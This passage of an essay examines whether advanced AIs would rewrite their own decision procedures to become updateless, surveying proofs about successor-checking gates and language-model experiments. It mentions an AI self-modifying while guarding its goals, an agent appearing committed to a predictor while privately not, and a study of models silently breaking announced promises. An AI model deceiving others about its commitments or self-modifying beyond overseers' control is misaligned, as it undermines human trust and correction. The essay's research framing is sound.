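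Salib does not discuss an AI that changes only its decision procedure. An agent that only installs a policy of paying Omega keeps its goals and gets no better at seizing resources, so in principle it has little to fear from its successor. But if it can make the change only by retraining, it risks changing its goals as well. With the sums above, a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining its goals would be enough to deter it from making the change.

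Part of Salib's argument even supports the forecast. He suggests that AIs could cooperate to prevent self-improvement because they might be able to show each other their code or infer what an exact copy would do. An AI that expects others to read its code is in the same position as Column in McClennen's game, and could gain by installing a suitable policy before they read it.

The AI would also want to check a rewrite before installing it. Moser, Frolov and colleagues prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) that no program can do this perfectly. They consider a *gate*, a program that always outputs a verdict on whether a proposed successor is better than the current agent. For any gate, there is a possible successor that runs the gate on itself, then fails at its task if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it. The gate's verdict on that successor is therefore wrong.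 Letting the gate use randomness and make occasional mistakes does not avoid the problem.

This needn't stop an AI that wants to become updateless, because it needs only one successor that it can show to be better and doesn't have to judge every possible successor correctly. A gate that requires a sound proof of improvement never accepts a bad successor, though it rejects infinitely many good ones. The theorem also doesn't favour any decision theory, since causal and evidential agents could both use gates and still disagree about what counts as an improvement.

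Another result from Moser and colleagues may matter more in practice. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, but too slowly to score on a test that counts only answers given within a minute. Each successor learns to solve one task quickly but loses the ability to solve another. After five rewrites, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve at all has fallen from ten to five. An AI that tried out a new decision procedure only on short problems could make a similar mistake, since the drawbacks of a permanent policy might take years to appear.

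### Agents without a single set of beliefs

The ideal agent uses one set of probabilities to rank policies for its whole future. Soto thinks real agents are more like collections of rules of thumb that have survived because they worked. It isn't clear how such an agent could settle everything in advance. Soto compares the attempt to planning a move in a board game and then discovering that the rules don't allow it.

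These agents may still be updateless in some situations. Soto's example is people who value punishing wrongdoers for its own sake. They will punish a crime even when it is too late to deter it, much as an updateless agent carries out a policy after learning that it will bring no further benefit.

Soto's alternative to complete updatelessness is an agent with two parts. A small part, which does little computation and learns slowly, sets policy for a larger part that learns much faster. If the small part decides that paying Omega is right, the agent will pay for a long time, even though the larger part knows how each coin landed. The small part may eventually reverse that decision, and the agent will then stop paying.

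An ideal agent that foresaw this would have a reason to stop the small part from learning, as with the lagging prior in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. But an agent can see that reason only if it can compare policies for its whole future, and Soto doubts that real agents can. They may be better off without this ability. An agent with exact probabilities for everything might turn itself into something bizarre because it thought somebody running a simulation would reward it. Soto expects agents with vaguer opinions to avoid this.

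Competition could also produce updateless agents, even if no agent chose to become one, because updateful agents that give in to threats might lose most of their resources. But Soto points out that a firm early commitment is a gamble. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who commits to going straight wins if the other swerves, but crashes if the other has made the same commitment.

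Suppose each commitment of this kind has a 90 per cent chance of doubling an agent's resources and a 10 per cent chance of destroying the agent. Each commitment raises the agent's expected resources by 80 per cent, but only about one agent in 200 survives fifty of them. This is mainly an objection to reckless commitments, since an updateless agent that cared enough about survival would install a more cautious policy. Soto thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences will settle on the same clearly defined degree of updatelessness.

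Real predictors also make mistakes, and an agent might profit from them. A reader of Soto's essay points out that an agent in counterfactual mugging would do better if it could convince Omega that it would pay, and then refuse. Its expected gain would be ½ × $1,000 = $500 instead of $450. A perfect predictor can't be fooled this way, but a real one has limited time and computing power. An agent that could deceive it would have a reason to appear committed to paying without actually being committed.

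### Tests on language models

There is no direct evidence about whether an AI would make itself updateless. Existing experiments mostly ask models what they think or would do. A direct test would offer a system a lasting change to how it makes decisions, sometimes before a coin toss and sometimes after it had seen the result. If the argument is right, an updateful system that understood the offer would accept a policy of paying if offered it before the toss, but decline it after seeing heads.

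*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) studied OpenAI models that are now several generations old. The researchers worried that as models got better at abandoning failing plans, they might also reconsider the goals their developers had given them. In one experiment, the models began solving quadratic equations by factoring, which was not supposed to work. The researchers then asked the model at successive points in each solution whether it should switch methods. GPT-4 said yes more often closer to the point where it had switched, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not. In another experiment, four models chose repeatedly among three gambles with different average payoffs, and none reliably settled on the best one.

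Their third experiment came closest to self-modification. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion, and looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone with these preferences might pay for several trades and end up with the card they started with. GPT-4 had fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo, and always chose to remove a cycle when the researchers pointed it out.

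The result suggests that GPT-4 favoured consistency when it reflected on its preferences. But GPT-4 only had to say that it would change them, and a fully updateful agent can also have preferences without cycles.

Newer models understand decision theory much better. DTBench, a multiple-choice benchmark on Newcomb-like problems, has 407 questions with objectively correct answers. Random guessing would get 40 per cent of them right, according to Epoch AI. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent. A model this good can probably work out what a policy is worth when a question describes the problem, though it might not notice such a problem by itself.

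DTBench also has 130 questions about which decisions and theories a model favours. In the discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of another Anthropic model, people who work on the benchmark say these questions mainly concern EDT and CDT, and that only a few, on cases such as Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging, distinguish updateful theories from updateless ones. They found 17 relevant questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, and only two of these clearly made that distinction. The team was tentatively planning to measure updatelessness separately.

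A model's answer to a famous problem may not show how it would choose in general. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test of seven models from early 2026, all of which took one box in Newcomb's problem. Two switched to taking both boxes when the million-dollar prize was cut to $1,001.

If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box is then worth about $991 and taking both is worth about $1,010. An updateless agent choosing in advance would therefore take both. Grok 4 worked out roughly these figures and still took one box. The author thought this might be a sign of principle, but Grok may have been repeating the usual answer to Newcomb's problem.

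Training can change a model's views on decision theory without any self-modification. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which the model Kimi K2.6 played against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. The researchers collected 16 answers at a time, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and trained the model to give high-scoring answers more often.

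If eight of the 16 answers choose to cooperate, each of those eight scores about −0.07, while each answer that chooses to defect scores about 1.07. The training therefore reinforces defection, even though the copies would all do better if they all cooperated. After the training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory.

The researchers also asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for their views, and each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. But a stated preference for a theory doesn't establish that a model follows it. If a model did follow functional decision theory, it wouldn't need to rewrite itself to become updateless, because the theory already includes updateless choice. If training had made the model a causal agent, the argument would predict that it became son of CDT once it could rewrite itself.

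Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine leading models in games where players publicly announced an action and could then privately choose another. The models departed from their announcements in about 56.6 per cent of scenarios, and most of the models did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise. Some departures helped the other players, and promising something to others is different from rewriting oneself. Still, the result suggests that announcing a policy isn't enough to make a model updateless.

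### How much the question matters now

In 2016, Christiano called several problems more pressing than decision theory, including how to keep a system aligned as it searches for solutions and learns from limited data. He considered such problems much more likely to be fatal by default, and did not expect progress on decision theory to make them easier. He also saw a reasonably good chance that questions about decision theory would become obsolete once people knew more about building AIs for particular tasks.

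This view is most plausible if people keep control over how an AI changes. They could then correct a bad decision theory before the AI made it permanent. In a case like retro blackmail, though, the correction might come too late.

The Kimi experiment suggests a more immediate concern, that developers could unintentionally push a model towards CDT. The paper does not establish how large this effect would be in ordinary training, where the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker, and it suggests that developers might be able to override the effect easily.
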